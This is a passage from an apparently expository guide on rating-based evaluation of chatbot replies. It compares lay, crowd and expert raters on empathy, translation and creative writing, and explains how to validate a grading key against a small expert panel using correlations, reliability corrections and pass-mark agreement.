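The same ratings show whether people could tell the four criteria apart. Haldar and colleagues treated a group's scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters and calculated alpha between them. A high value means summaries that scored high on one criterion also scored high on the other. Alpha averaged 0.45 over the six pairs of criteria for the crowd, with none below 0.36, and 0.05 for the experts.

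The crowd's pattern is typical of a halo effect, in which one overall impression determines the scores on separate criteria. For example, another summary about the palace guard contained "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, because the repetition was bad writing but made nothing false. The crowd gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency.

The contrast between 0.45 and 0.05 somewhat exaggerates the difference between the groups. The experts' scores for coherence and relevance were correlated (0.52), as were their scores for consistency and fluency (0.43), but four slightly negative correlations pulled the average down to 0.05. If we ignore the signs, the experts' average is 0.27. The negative values may again reflect how the experts used the scale, because they gave nearly every summary a high score for consistency and fluency but only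 about half of them a high score for coherence.

A halo effect also can't fully explain why the crowd disagreed with the experts. If the crowd's overall impressions had been sound, its scores on each criterion would still have correlated positively with the experts' scores. The crowd's impressions must have depended largely on something the experts didn't value, and neither study establishes what it was.

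How much a halo matters to the empathy team depends on whether the team wants one score or several. Suppose a reply deserves 5 for warmth, 3 for understanding and 1 for respect. If every rater has an overall impression of 3 and moves each score halfway towards it, the panel's averages will be 4, 3 and 2. The average of the three criteria is still 3, so a key with one overall score per reply would be unaffected. But a developer using the separate scores to diagnose the chatbot's faults would mistake a serious weakness in respect for a mild one.

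A halo also makes a key look more reliable. In the pilot study from the earlier example, 30 raters scored three criteria, and most of the remaining error came from replies that were good on one criterion and bad on another. If a halo erased those differences, the reliability would rise from 0.84 to 0.94, even though the panel provided less information.

Crowdworkers' ratings don't always show a strong halo. Gienapp and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers to search queries, and found an average rank correlation of 0.37 between their seven criteria. The highest, 0.57, was between covering many aspects of a topic and covering them in detail, which we would expect to go together. The lowest, 0.18, was between covering many aspects and being easy to follow. These figures aren't directly comparable with alpha, and there were no expert figures to show how strongly the criteria should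 have correlated. But the pattern makes sense if the crowdworkers paid attention to each question.

The questions may have helped, because Gienapp and colleagues asked which answer "explains things more in detail" or "has a more consistent writing style", which is easier to judge than coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. The team could similarly ask which of two replies refers to more of what the user wrote, instead of asking raters to score understanding.

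### Expectations and style

People can form an overall impression before they have seen any output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Each person first saw a web page introducing the model. The page described the model accurately for a third of them, described a better model for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

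Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people who had read an understated one. The difference narrowed with use but didn't disappear. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model people had used, and the descriptions had no detectable effect on it.

People changed their opinion of a model mainly according to whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in using it. The quality of their work didn't predict the change. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because opinions, expectations and confidence all came from the same people's questionnaires, and people who are pleased with a session may give high ratings on all three. Morabito and colleagues also asked about whole models rather than single outputs, so the effect on a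 grading key could be larger or smaller.

If expectations also affect the scores of single replies, the kind of error depends on what raters know. Telling everyone that all the replies come from an excellent new chatbot may do little more than shift every score by about the same amount. But if raters can see which chatbot wrote each reply, the famous one may gain an advantage, which changes the ranking. Hiding the source prevents that advantage and costs nothing.

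Raters can see a reply's length, confidence and smooth prose at a glance, while checking its accuracy takes work, so people in a hurry may all rely on the same cues. Gienapp and colleagues cite earlier work by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that a single overall judgement tends to neglect factual accuracy and consistency. A confident tone probably has most influence where raters can't check the content. For example, a reply that firmly gives the wrong opening hours for a helpline may seem more helpful than one that tells the user to look them up.

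Model judges may have the same weakness. Haldar and colleagues cite research in which model judges often rewarded style over substance. A model judge's agreement with a non-expert panel therefore doesn't confirm the panel's key, because both may have responded to the same polished style.

But a preference for longer outputs isn't always an error. When Fabbri and colleagues compared the summarisation systems, those that wrote longer summaries tended to get higher expert scores for consistency (a rank correlation of 0.43), perhaps because systems that copied whole sentences from the article wrote longer and more accurate summaries. Length was almost unrelated to coherence (−0.03). Both figures are uncertain because there were so few systems. For individual summaries, Haldar and colleagues tried to predict the experts' scores from 13 surface features, including length and punctuation, and reached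 an alpha of at most 0.14.

The empathy team should therefore check whether the panel overrates long replies relative to the specialists, rather than simply penalising length. For each reply both have rated, the team can subtract the specialists' score from the panel's and see whether the difference grows with length. The same check works for any feature the team can measure, such as the number of stock phrases.

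### Amateur and professional judges of translation

Machine translation researchers have compared crowdworkers with professionals for years. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which re-examined an early claim that machines had matched human translators, describes a comparison across 11 languages. In that comparison, crowdworkers made very few corrections and gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did in every language pair. The higher scores alone might have been a constant shift that did not affect which system came first.

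Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found all three kinds of shared error. They had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same news translations from 0 to 6. The English-to-German set included three human translations and seven machine translations. The third human translation was an existing one that linguists had reworded as much as they could.

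| English to German | Crowd's average | Professionals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

Across all ten translations, the crowd's scores averaged about a point higher than the professionals'. They also covered a narrower range, with 0.46 points between the best and the worst compared with 1.84 for the professionals. Neither difference affects the order. But the professionals ranked the reworded translation above every machine system, while the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. This error is item-specific, and it lowers the scores of translations that depart from the original's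 wording, as a skilled translator's might.

The reworded translation was an exception in German. The professionals' and the crowd's average ratings for the ten translations correlate at about 0.92, so the crowd's ranking was mostly right. For Chinese to English, the correlation is only about 0.43. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked a machine system first, one human translation second and the other seventh.

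Some of this may be random error. Each sentence or short passage had only one crowd rating, although each system's average covered 2,000 ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, such an average has a standard error of about 0.02. The crowd's averages for Chinese all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so chance could have changed the order of systems with similar averages. But chance is unlikely to explain why the crowd saw so little of the gap between human and machine translations that was obvious to the professionals.

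Both those systems and that rating method are now old. A newer method, error span annotation, has raters mark the faulty parts of a translation before they score it. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) notes that the method's developers claim it also makes non-expert raters usable. Later results on English-to-Russian translation suggest that this depends heavily on who the non-experts are.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) measured how often different groups picked the same winner as professional linguists in 300 pairs of translations. Another professional did so 75% of the time. Native Russian speakers with strong English but no translation training did so 68% of the time when they saw the two translations side by side and 65% when they saw them separately. The ordinary annotators from an annual translation competition did so 43% of the time. That figure is probably below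 50% because of ties, since people who mark few errors will often give two translations the same score.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) counted the errors that similar groups found. The competition's annotators marked 0.65 errors per passage in a median time of 34 seconds, the screened non-experts marked 3.34 in two and a half minutes, and the professionals marked 4.66 in more than six minutes. The two non-expert groups used the same method, but their error counts differed more from each other than the screened group's count differed from the professionals'. This gives the empathy team a reason to screen its raters and pay them for enough time before it pays for more raters.

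To test whether more ratings would help, Popov, Negodin and colleagues also raised the number of screened non-experts per passage from one to three. The scores became more stable, but the ranking of the eight translations moved only slightly closer to the professionals'. The professionals had narrowly ranked the human translation first. The non-experts had ranked it third, with a score of 73.0 out of 100, and it stayed third after the extra ratings, with 72.9.

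This could be an error that the non-experts shared and averaging kept, or the non-experts may have judged a different quality well. Their instructions were mainly about whether a translation preserved the meaning of the original. The professionals scored accuracy and fluency separately, and their ranking used the average of the two. On accuracy alone, the professionals also put the human translation third, behind the same two machine systems.

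## Qualities on which experts and lay people hold different standards

When the empathy team's panel disagrees with the team's specialists, the panel may be wrong, or it may be judging a different quality, like the non-experts who ranked a human translation third. A rater has made a mistake if they would withdraw their score after noticing what they had overlooked, but if they would still keep it, they hold a different standard.

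If the lay panel overrates a reply by mistake, the team should move the grading key towards the specialists' score. But if the panel wants something different from a reply than the specialists do, moving the key only replaces one group's preferences with the other's, and the team needs a reason to prefer the specialists.

### Where experts and crowds disagree about empathy

Kumar and colleagues took 50 supportive conversations from each of four datasets. Each dataset came with a framework, a set of questions for raters, and the four frameworks have 21 questions, or components, in total. Three experts answered every question, giving 1,050 ratings each. Crowdworkers gave 2,844 ratings in total, and three language models gave 3,150 in total.

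The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58. When Kumar and colleagues compared the experts' median score with the crowd's average, the median kappa was 0.33. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used in their main analysis, it was 0.60. (Their discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowd, but their table of results supports 0.33.)

The model scored higher than the experts, but on an easier comparison, because the median of three scores contains less random error than a single score. If we treat kappa as a correlation, a fourth expert as good as the other three would agree with their average at about 0.68, so the model was close to expert level but probably a little below it.

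The medians for each framework, worked out from the same results, show that the crowd's performance varied a great deal:

| Framework | Components | Crowd ratings per conversation | Two experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 3 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| EPITOME | 3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Perceived Empathy | 9 | 2 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
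| Lend an Ear | 6 | 2 to 11, usually about 3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The crowd agreed least with the experts on Perceived Empathy, especially on the six questions about how the recipient would feel, such as how understood or accepted. Agreement on these was between 0.14 and 0.20. On the other three questions, about how much emotional support, practical advice and effort the responder gave, it was 0.33 or 0.34.

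The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Three components measure faults, such as dismissing the partner's emotions, so at least 15 of those 18 differences favoured the supporter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers judged what the supporter meant, while the experts judged what the supporter wrote. If so, the crowd wasn't necessarily wrong, because a lonely person may also give a stranger credit for meaning well, even when the message is clumsy.

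The Perceived Empathy dataset makes it possible to check this because the recipients of the replies also rated them. On six of the nine components, the crowd agreed with the recipients more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11. The experts agreed well with each other about how a recipient would feel, but their ratings hardly agreed with what recipients reported.

Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reported that the models judged empathy much better than non-experts. That is true if the experts' scores are the standard, but it doesn't show that the models would predict a recipient's feelings better than the non-experts did.

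Kumar and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the crowd's success. Recipients and crowdworkers may both have felt that they ought to be polite about a stranger's attempt to help. Both groups would then have inflated their scores, and their agreement would be weak evidence about empathy.

Such inflation would lower the experts' kappa with the recipients, but it would have to be large to explain the whole difference. Suppose the experts and the crowd ranked the replies equally well, everyone's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the crowd's average was the same as the recipients'. The experts would then have to score three points lower than the recipients on a seven-point scale for their kappa to fall from 0.33 to 0.11. Correlation would be a better test of this explanation than kappa, since a constant shift in scores doesn't affect it.

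The six components also overlap, so they aren't six separate findings. People who feel validated, for example, usually also feel affirmed. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, over 90% of the variation in the experts' scores could be predicted from their scores on the others.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that averaging crowdworkers' ratings doesn't close the gap with experts, but they had only a few ratings per conversation to average. Suppose a typical conversation had three, and any two crowdworkers' ratings correlate at between 0.16 and 0.30. If we again treat kappa as a correlation, averaging 30 ratings per conversation would raise the crowd's agreement with the experts from 0.33 to between 0.42 and 0.50. This would be a useful improvement, but still well short of the 0.68 expected of a fourth expert. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from something the crowdworkers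 had in common.

### Telling a mistake from a different standard

The simplest test is whether instruction narrows the gap. The team could teach a random half of its panel what the specialists look for, have them practise on examples, and then ask both halves to score new replies. If the instructed half's scores are closer to the specialists' than the other half's are, at least some of the original gap came from things that people can learn to notice.

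Kumar and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. The eight crowdworkers who rated the EPITOME conversations had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Even on one of the clearest questions, whether a reply explored the writer's experiences, they still agreed with the experts less (0.51) than the experts agreed with each other (0.76). Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that training doesn't close the gap.

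But they had no untrained group rating the same conversations. The trained crowdworkers came closer to the experts than the other crowds did, with a median kappa of 0.51 compared with 0.26 for the 18 components in the other frameworks, even though each conversation had only one rating. This doesn't prove that training worked, because EPITOME's questions and three-point scale may have been easier, but it makes the opposite conclusion doubtful.

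Instruction can also lead lay raters to apply the specialists' standard without agreeing with it. A rater can learn that specialists mark "we all wish things were different" as dismissive, and start marking it that way while still finding it kind. The team therefore also needs to find out whether lay raters agree with the specialists' reason.

A study could show raters a reply they have already scored, along with a specialist's reason for scoring it differently, and ask whether they want to change their score. It should not reveal who gave the reason, since people may defer to a professional. Some raters should see a plausible but irrelevant reason instead, to measure how many change their scores just because they were asked. Specialists should also see the lay raters' reasons, since they may change their own scores if, for example, they hadn't considered that a frightened person might prefer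 a short answer to a thorough one.

The two tests together give four possible results:

| | Lay raters accept the specialists' reason | Lay raters reject it |
|---|---|---|
| They can apply it to new replies | The gap was mostly a mistake | They hold a different standard |
| They can't apply it to new replies | The skill takes longer to learn, or the reason is too vague | Unclear, since they may not have understood what they rejected |

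Some evidence suggests that lay people accept experts' criteria for empathy. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), participants reliably recognised replies that met such criteria as more empathic. People who practised with personalised feedback also came to write more empathically than a control group or a group that got general feedback by video. The paper describes a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to express it.

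This result and the crowd's poor agreement with experts in the earlier study can both be true, though they seem to conflict. People may notice that one reply is better than another but rate both generously, or they may recognise clear cases and miss subtle ones. Either way, ordinary people seem to recognise the experts' standard, so the empathy team should treat at least part of the gap between its lay and expert ratings as a mistake by the lay raters.

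The remaining test is which group better predicts the outcome that matters. The team can run it without agreeing on who is right, but has to name the outcome before looking at the results. The recipients' ratings support using the crowd if the aim is for users to feel understood straight away. They aren't enough to choose between the groups if the aim is for users to be coping better a month later, because a reply can be pleasant to read and still leave somebody worse off. The specialists may know more about that, but the team would have to follow up with the users to find out.

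### Trained writers and ordinary readers

The case for two standards is stronger for creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked both language models and writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) to imitate the style of 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which.

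Some of the models worked from instructions and examples alone. In another condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table gives the share of pairs in which readers chose the model's excerpt, with the reported odds ratio in brackets. (The percentages for the prompted models are worked out from the odds ratios.)

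| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Prompted models, quality of writing | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Fine-tuned model, quality of writing | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

Experts and general readers chose opposite winners for quality when the models had only instructions. There were so many general readers that chance is a very unlikely explanation. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model, though general readers still preferred it by a wider margin. The groups' standards must overlap, since the same change in the writing improved both groups' opinion of it.

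The general readers hardly agreed among themselves about the quality of the prompted models' writing, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a key with a reliability of 0.80 would need about 46 general readers per pair, but only six MFA-trained ones. There may be several lay standards rather than one, and Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because ordinary readers' tastes are so diverse. A key built from 46 general readers, which a developer could easily afford, would look like the public's verdict even though a majority of 57% leaves out many people.

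Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had judges explain each choice in two to five sentences. The study has the same design as the earlier one, with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, and probably shares much of its data, so it doesn't independently confirm the preferences. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that an excerpt was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and about how these served the meaning.

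These reasons suggest different standards more than mistakes. A reader who wants a passage to be easy to follow, and picks the one that is, hasn't overlooked anything by their own standard. Clichés are harder to classify, because a phrase that an editor has seen many times may be new to someone who reads two novels a year. That reader doesn't know the phrase is common, but might still like it after being told.

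The experts' preferences may also have had less to do with quality than they believed. The more confidently a commercial detector identified a prompted excerpt as machine-written, the less likely MFA-trained readers were to choose it. This relationship was much weaker among general readers. The density of clichés and other measurable features of style explained only about 16% of the effect. The experts may have disliked other faults that the detector also picked up, or they may have recognised a machine's style and marked it down for that. In either case, fine-tuning would have made them more likely to choose the excerpts, because the detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

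Interviews with 21 of the writers give some support to the second explanation. When they learned that they had preferred a machine's excerpt, some began to question their criteria for good writing, and some decided that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it. A blind comparison can't measure intention, so a team that uses experts' blind scores as its standard should check that the experts still accept that standard after learning who or what wrote the texts they chose.

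Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Reader is the Metric*. They took 1,471 stories from five public datasets, rated by 101 critics, students and lay readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features the model relied on most.

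When Marco and colleagues sorted the readers into two groups by these features alone, one group was mainly lay readers and the other was mainly critics and professional writers, with the literature students split between them. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered more to the lay group, while variety of themes, rhythm and emotional tone mattered more to the experts. Marco and colleagues argue that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

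This division is less certain than it looks because the groups read different stories. Business students preferred the machine's text 58% of the time, but they were comparing a small language model with average writers. Critics preferred machine text 2% of the time in one dataset and 13% in another, but the human texts they read were from *The New Yorker* and the novelist Patricio Pron. A feature can predict readers' choices only if it varies among the stories they read, so the split between the groups may partly reflect the difference in their reading material. Only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers. The comparisons by Chakrabarty and colleagues are more convincing evidence of a difference between experts and lay people because both groups judged the same kinds of pairs.

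### Replies with more than one defensible score

Experts and lay people can also appear to hold different standards when they differ only in how they resolve doubt. Suppose 100 lay raters and 100 specialists judge whether a reply is dismissive. In each group, 20 people think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 50 think either is. The lay raters give the supporter the benefit of the doubt, so 40 of their 50 undecided members say "no". The specialists are more cautious, so 40 of their 50 say "yes".

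| | Lay raters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose: "yes" | 30% | 60% |
| Could defend "yes" | 70% | 70% |
| Could defend "no" | 80% | 80% |

A majority vote gives opposite answers for the two groups, although they have the same opinion of the reply.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such items indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They separate three sources of variation in ratings: real differences in how people interpret the question, lapses of attention, and the effect of making people pick one answer when they would accept several. To address the last, they ask raters for a response set, which includes every answer the rater considers reasonable.

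A team that scores model judges by how often they match the majority's forced choice may favor the judge that breaks ties as the panel does over the one that assesses the replies most accurately. In a later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. Validation with forced choices sometimes led to the choice of a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets.

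Response sets don't remove the need to compare groups. Guerdan and colleagues assume that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is unlikely in a panel that mixes novices with specialists. The empathy team should collect some response sets from each group and analyse the groups separately. If the specialists could defend the panel's usual score, the disagreement is fairly harmless. If hardly anyone in one group could defend the other group's score, the team has to decide whose standard to use.

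### Choosing a standard, or keeping several

The simplest choice is to use one group's ratings and say whose they are. A key made from ordinary adults' ratings could be labeled "how comforting adults without training find the reply" instead of "empathy". Readers would then know what a high score means, and it would be harder to use the key to claim that a chatbot meets a clinical standard. Someone selling novels to the public could reasonably choose general readers, while the editor of a literary magazine would choose people more like the MFA-trained ones.

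If both standards matter, the team can keep two keys, though it would have to pay for two sets of ratings. A new version of the chatbot might improve on one key and get worse on the other, which a single key would not show. Someone would then have to decide which result mattered more.

Averaging expert and lay ratings hides the difference between them. General readers chose the prompted models' writing 57% of the time and MFA-trained readers 27%, so an equal mixture gives 42%, which looks like a mild preference for human writing that neither group had. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) found that literary experts and literature enthusiasts judged very short Spanish stories differently. It recommends an evaluation that draws on both groups, which is sensible as long as the evaluation keeps their scores separate.

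Partial credit keeps a single key but allows several answers. Medical educators use it in script concordance tests, which ask how a new piece of information should change a doctor's opinion of an uncertain case. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the questions first. An examinee then earns

credit for an answer = panel members who chose it ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

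In script concordance tests, the most popular answer among experienced clinicians earns full marks, and a minority's answer earns partial credit because it may still have clinical value. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, justify this scoring by noting that experienced clinicians interpret the same facts differently, within the range of acceptable practice.

Partial credit suits disagreements like the one among the psychiatrists about boundaries. Suppose ten specialists score a reply, and six give it a 4 while four give it a 2. The average is 3.2, which is close to a 3, a score none of them gave. Partial credit divides the number of specialists who chose a score by the number who chose the most common score, so a grader earns 1 for a 4, 0.67 for a 2, and nothing for a 3.

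However, partial credit can give a random grader a higher score than a consistent one. A grader who always sides with the minority scores 0.67 on every reply like this one. A grader who tosses a coin between 2 and 4 averages 0.83, despite applying no standard. A separate key for each camp would reveal the difference, because the coin-tosser would match each key only half the time, while a consistent grader would match one key every time.

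The formula also ignores how far an answer is from the panel's. *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test* (Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from earlier critics in which the whole panel answers "strengthened". An examinee who answers "extremely strengthened" gets 0, as does one who answers "extremely weakened". *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing such tests, acknowledges that the best scoring method is still in dispute.

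Even experts should not be expected to score perfectly under this system. Deschênes and colleagues had 14 experts judge 32 professional situations, then marked each expert against the panel. The experts averaged 82% when their own answers counted towards the key and 76% when they didn't. The lower figure is the fairer benchmark for a new grader, whose answers had no part in making the key. One expert scored only 52% against the other 13, but it's impossible to tell from the scores whether this reflects an unusual standard or poor judgement.

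That problem is more serious with non-experts. Test developers choose the panel so that even its minority answers deserve some respect, as when 13 geriatricians set the key for the test in *Pain Management in Older Adults*. A large lay panel will include careless and confused people, and its answers may cover the whole scale. Suppose 100 raters score a reply from 1 to 5, and the five scores get 10, 30, 35, 20 and 5 votes respectively. A 2 then earns 0.86, a 4 earns 0.57, and even a 5 earns 0.14, so random errors get credit as if they were considered opinions. The team should reserve partial credit for scores that raters have defended, either in a response set or after seeing the opposing reason.

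Finally, the team could drop the disputed replies. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a test for medical school applicants. The test's developers had a panel of 102 staff, alumni and junior doctors and 20 student representatives answer its questions. They kept a question only if at least 70% of the panel chose the same side of the scale, "appropriate" or "not appropriate". They removed 176 of the 588 questions, or 30%.

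This is fair to applicants, who shouldn't lose a place over a question on which the profession disagrees. It suits the empathy team less well, because its chatbot will keep producing replies that divide raters whether or not the key includes them. If the team removes the replies on which lay raters and specialists disagree, its agreement figures will rise, but it will no longer be able to tell which group a grader agrees with when the two differ.

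## Checking a key against a small expert panel

Suppose the empathy team decides to use its specialists' standard. The three specialists have time to score 80 replies each, and 30 non-experts have already supplied a key for thousands of replies. The team can compare the key with the specialists' scores on the replies that both groups scored, but a poorly designed comparison can make a bad key look good or a good one look bad.

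### Designing the check

A sound check has five steps:

1. Decide what the key is for, and what result it has to achieve, before collecting any specialist ratings.
2. Sample replies from the whole range of quality, with extra ones from the close cases.
3. Have at least three specialists score every sampled reply. Each works alone, without seeing the key, the other specialists' scores or the name of the chatbot.
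4. Score each specialist against the others to find the expert ceiling, meaning the agreement that experts reach with one another.
5. Compare the key with the specialists only on replies that played no part in making it.

Which errors matter depends on how the key will be used. A team that rejects every reply below 2.5 out of 5 needs accurate scores around 2.5, while a team that compares two chatbots needs a key that favours neither. The specialists can choose the pass mark by sorting a separate batch of replies into acceptable and unacceptable and finding the score that best divides them. The first team might then require the key to make the same accept-or-reject decision as the specialists on at least 85% of replies. If the team set this requirement after seeing the results, it could probably find some statistic on which the key did well.

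To illustrate the second step, suppose the key puts 4,000 of 5,000 replies far from the pass mark and 1,000 close to it, and the specialists rate 25 random replies from each group. The key agrees with them on 24 of the far replies and 15 of the close ones, or 78% of the sample. But far replies make up 80% of the total, so the estimated agreement for all 5,000 is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 89%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a simple random sample of 50, because the specialists rated more of the close replies, where disagreement is more common.

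The team has to weight its other statistics the same way. Otherwise, a sample with many terrible and many excellent replies would raise the correlation, just as obviously bad responses do on situational judgement tests.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, applies similar reasoning to whole types of judgement. In one example, a model judge's ratings explain 80% of the variance in human ratings for one type and 30% for another. The most efficient design has people rate 33 items of the first type and 61 of the second. In Kim's comparisons, such designs saved at most about 13% over equal sampling, so a rough allocation is good enough.

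*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that two raters provide no consensus, so comparing a substitute with them mostly shows which one it agrees with more. The third step therefore uses three specialists.

Teams can easily break the fifth step without noticing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting a model judge's prompt after looking over its disagreements with people will fit the judge to those particular items. A team does the same with a non-expert key when it drops the raters who disagree with the specialists, or chooses the averaging method that best matches the specialists. The empathy team could use 30 of its 80 replies for decisions like these and keep the other 50 for the check.

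### The expert ceiling

To find the ceiling, the team compares each expert with the average of the other two, then compares the key with those same two-expert averages. In the earlier example, each expert's scores correlated 0.8 with the deserved scores, so one expert should correlate about 0.71 with the average of the other two. A key from 30 novices who share no errors should reach 0.81, which exceeds the ceiling because an average of 30 people contains less random error than one expert's scores. If the team instead compared the key with the average of all three experts, the expected correlation would be 0.85, and part of the key's lead would come from the lower random error in the three-expert average.

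This ceiling describes a typical specialist. Scores with no error could reach the square root of the panel's reliability, which is 0.92 for a reliability of 0.84. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both ceilings and notes that a result can exceed either by chance in a finite sample.

The two ceilings can be far apart. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compares an automatic scorer of second-language speech with the consensus of 80 raters. The consensus on fluency was so reliable that a perfect scorer could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with it, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62. A scorer that reached 0.70 would therefore be better than one trained rater but still far from perfect.

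A key's percent agreement with experts also needs to be compared with how often the experts agree with each other. In *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people with doctoral-level expertise chose the better of two answers to research questions. A model judge agreed with their choices 71% of the time, or 74% when it also used written criteria. The experts agreed with each other only 84% of the time, so the judge with criteria was about 10 points below expert agreement, though it was 26 points below 100%.

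A low ceiling should worry the team more than it reassures them, because even a poor key could match it.

### What each statistic detects

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 versions of model judges with workers who had experience in the relevant occupations. The workers scored AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. When a worker scored two responses differently, 25 of the 33 judges put them in the same order at least 60% of the time, with ties counted as half. But the workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share each judge found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Someone who chose a judge by its ranking ability could therefore have greatly overestimated or underestimated how often AI responses were acceptable.

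The empathy team therefore needs several statistics:

| Check | Error it detects | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Replies in the wrong order | A constant shift or a compressed range |
| Mean difference | A constant shift | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Slope | A compressed range | Errors unrelated to a reply's quality |
| Agreement at the pass mark | Wrong decisions to accept or reject | Errors far from the pass mark |
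| Results for each criterion | A weakness that the overall score hides | Favouritism towards one chatbot |
| Comparison of chatbots | Favouritism towards one chatbot | Errors that affect every chatbot equally |

The slope comes from fitting a line that predicts the key from the specialists' average. A key that uses the same range as the specialists should have a slope of 1, but random error in the specialists' average lowers it. With a panel reliability of 0.84, even a key with the right range would have a slope of about 0.84. The team should therefore divide the slope by the panel's reliability, so an observed 0.50 becomes 0.60.

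A small mean difference doesn't guarantee correct decisions at the pass mark. One of Lyu and Thompson's judges, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers on average, but its scores bunched together near the pass mark, and its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points higher than theirs. Averaging also makes scores bunch together, so the team should compare its key with the specialists' average rather than with individual specialists. The team should also count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because accepting a dismissive reply may do more harm than rejecting a kind one.

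Results can differ greatly between criteria. Calderon and colleagues tested six model judges on replies to young queer people who had asked for emotional support. All six could acceptably replace the human experts in judging whether a reply was sensitive, but none could on four of the other nine questions. An overall result would have hidden this difference. The judges often failed on questions that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

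Scores can also agree well with human ratings on single outputs and still give wrong comparisons between groups of outputs. Arawjo gives an example with 860 real essays on four topics. The average scores of six model judges agreed well with human raters' scores (a weighted kappa of 0.66). A standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference in quality between the topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06, and with so many essays, these small biases were enough to produce a significant result.

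The empathy team should therefore calculate the mean difference between the key and the specialists separately for each chatbot. With 50 replies, the team can detect only strong favouritism. If 25 replies come from each of two chatbots, and the differences between the key and the specialists have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% interval for the favouritism is about ±0.44 points, and two good chatbots could easily differ by less than that.

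### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Random error in either set of scores lowers their correlation. Psychologists have long used a formula that estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the key × reliability of the panel)

The earlier reliabilities were 0.85 for 30 novices and 0.84 for three experts, so the divisor is 0.845. This is also the correlation the team should expect if the key has no shared error. If the team observes 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.70/0.845, or 0.83.

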